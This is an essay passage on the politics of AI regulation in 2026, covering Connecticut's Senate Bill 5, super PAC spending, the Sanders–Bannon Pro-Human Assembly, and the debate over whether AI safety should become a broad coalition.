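Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, which the governor signed in May 2026, contains something for each camp. It passed by 131 votes to 17 in the House and 32 to 4 in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026). These are the main provisions on advanced models and on hiring, as set out in Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Legislation* (2026):

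| | Advanced models | Hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that use over 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model | Employers that use software to make or influence decisions about staff and applicants |
| Main duty | Not punishing employees who report catastrophic risks | Telling people about the software, its purpose and the personal data it uses |
| Extra duty | An anonymous reporting channel, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | None listed for employers |
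| Start | October 2026, or January 2027 for the channel | October 2027 |
| Penalty | Up to $1,000 per violation | The same as for unfair or deceptive trade practices |

A "catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, so an employee can report one before a disaster happens. On hiring, National Law Review's *SB 5* (2026) adds that an employer's use of such software "shall not be a defense" against a complaint of discrimination, although no court has tested this yet.

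Both parts are modest. Rejected applicants will learn that software was used to evaluate them, but these provisions don't require anyone to check whether the evaluation was fair. Engineers can report a danger without being fired, but the protection doesn't require the company to act on the report. A $1,000 penalty is 1/500,000 of annual revenue for the smallest company that needs a reporting channel.

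The law also shows how politicians can serve both camps without asking them to agree. Its two parts have separate definitions, duties and penalties, and legislators could repeal one without changing the other. Combining them may still help, because a bill with several groups of supporters is harder to defeat. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, unsuccessfully asked the governor for a veto. The law could still face federal opposition, and Dechert's *Bipartisan Support For AI Regulation In Connecticut* (2026) mentions Trump's December order as one possible source.

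### Money for candidates

In August 2025 the industry's supporters launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't coordinate with candidates). It supports candidates who favour AI development and opposes those who want to regulate it. The network started with more than $100 million, and its backers included Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* The Standard reports that Andreessen and his allies fund politicians in both parties, and that Anthropic leads an effort to match their spending.

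The main counterweight to one group of AI investors is another AI company, so ethicists who see corporate power as the problem have little reason to welcome an election in which both sides rely on it. Safety advocates have reason to worry too. Leicht writes that heavy industry spending has led some candidates to avoid the subject of AI altogether, and he fears that a sudden increase in money from AI companies' employees could have a similar effect.

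The spending didn't stop AI from becoming an election issue. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from November 2026 in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Far fewer people call AI the country's most important issue in Gallup polls, probably because the questions differ. The exit poll also doesn't show how many of these voters were thinking about electricity bills rather than biased software or extinction.

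### Sanders, Bannon and the "hoax"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The reasons it gave ranged from lost jobs and civil liberties to human extinction, so people could sign without agreeing about the danger. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

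The institute took the same approach at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) describes nearly 300 people in a ballroom, including religious leaders, actors, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. In March, the institute had issued 33 principles, including that humans must stay in charge of AI and that companies must answer for what it does. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) adds that the institute's declaration opposes concentrated power, as people in AI ethics have for years.

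Bernie Sanders and Bannon both attacked the power of technology companies, but they had little else in common. Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause the development of advanced AI, and promised a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and knowledge, and to remove all Chinese nationals from the laboratories, which would make it much harder to get China to agree to a treaty. The assembly was a coalition against leaving AI to the companies, but it had no common policy on China, one of the main issues its speakers raised.

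Trump had answered the day before, writing on his social network that the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Free Press Journal reports that he repeated the charge in a call to a technology conference, made through the phone of Nvidia's chief executive. The same article describes an essay in which Shyam Sankar, an executive at the data company Palantir, accused effective altruists of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans and used Sam Bankman-Fried as a warning. According to McQue, the Defense Department joined the criticism with a post that began, "Americanism, not effective altruism."

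These attacks resemble Gebru's 2022 essay on effective altruism and other ethicists' dismissals of existential risk, but Gebru wants stricter rules for companies, while Trump wants almost none. The resemblance gives critics who dismiss extinction risk a new reason to say clearly what rules they support, though it doesn't make the ethicists wrong.

On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Nobody can enforce it, so it satisfies neither Sanders nor Heidy Khlaaf, who wants mandatory audits.

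### A broad movement or a narrow one?

Before 2025, AI safety mostly relied on insiders who worked at AI companies or advised governments. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits them with parts of Biden's order and with the British institute, but notes that such gains have been fragile. Some activists have since moved closer to the ethicists' view of the industry. Felix de Simone of the campaign group PauseAI told Transformer that "we shouldn't trust industry", and complained that some people in AI safety still see certain AI companies as the good guys.

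A campaign about extinction alone may attract too few people to replace the insiders. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a randomised trial by Social Change Lab in March 2026, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Reading about extinction did the least to make them willing to act. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a San Francisco protest that month that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white.

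In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of the case for preparing against catastrophe doesn't depend on superintelligence. They credit effective altruists with championing pandemic preparation, which a 2019 report estimated would cost only $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as amplifying such dangers. They also object to treating biological risk as a problem for alignment researchers to solve, and consider warnings of extinction counterproductive for AI safety.

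They argue for a broad coalition for resilience, which people could join without having any opinion about rogue machines. It could include ethicists worried about the decline of journalism as well as experts on pandemics and cyberattacks. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, similarly expects a broader idea of safety to make coalitions easier, because specialists in ethics and software security would see that others valued their expertise. But people who expect an AI takeover would have to set aside their main demand. Stronger hospitals and better computer security are worth having, but they wouldn't slow the development of AI, and they might be useless against a machine that had already escaped control.

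Some safety advocates oppose a broad movement for practical reasons. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argues that nobody yet knows which policies will work, so the movement would have to keep changing its demands, and a mass following is hard to redirect. His *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* adds that an alliance with displaced workers could cost safety advocates the trust of officials who are wary of left-wing campaigns against technology. An alliance with conservatives may also have limits. *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, published in The Blaze, shares nearly all of Sanders's fears but raises the concern that regulation would build political values into AI systems, an objection that would probably extend to many of the fairness rules ethicists want.

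Ethicists have their own reasons to stay out. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, warned that even newcomers to AI safety with no interest in effective altruism must pass through institutions the movement has shaped. She also complained that the Bletchley summit's idea of safety ignored people who had lost state benefits or been refused asylum because of faulty software. She exaggerated in claiming that the summit was looking hundreds of years ahead, since many who warned of extinction feared it within decades. Her concern about institutions is harder to dismiss, because the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter that Gebru and her co-authors rejected, also organised the assembly and wrote its principles.

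A researcher who has spent her career working on discrimination may refuse to share a platform with a man who wants to expel scientists from laboratories because of their nationality. She could still join safety groups in opposing a ban on state AI laws, as Demand Progress did with Encode, without endorsing the groups' other goals.
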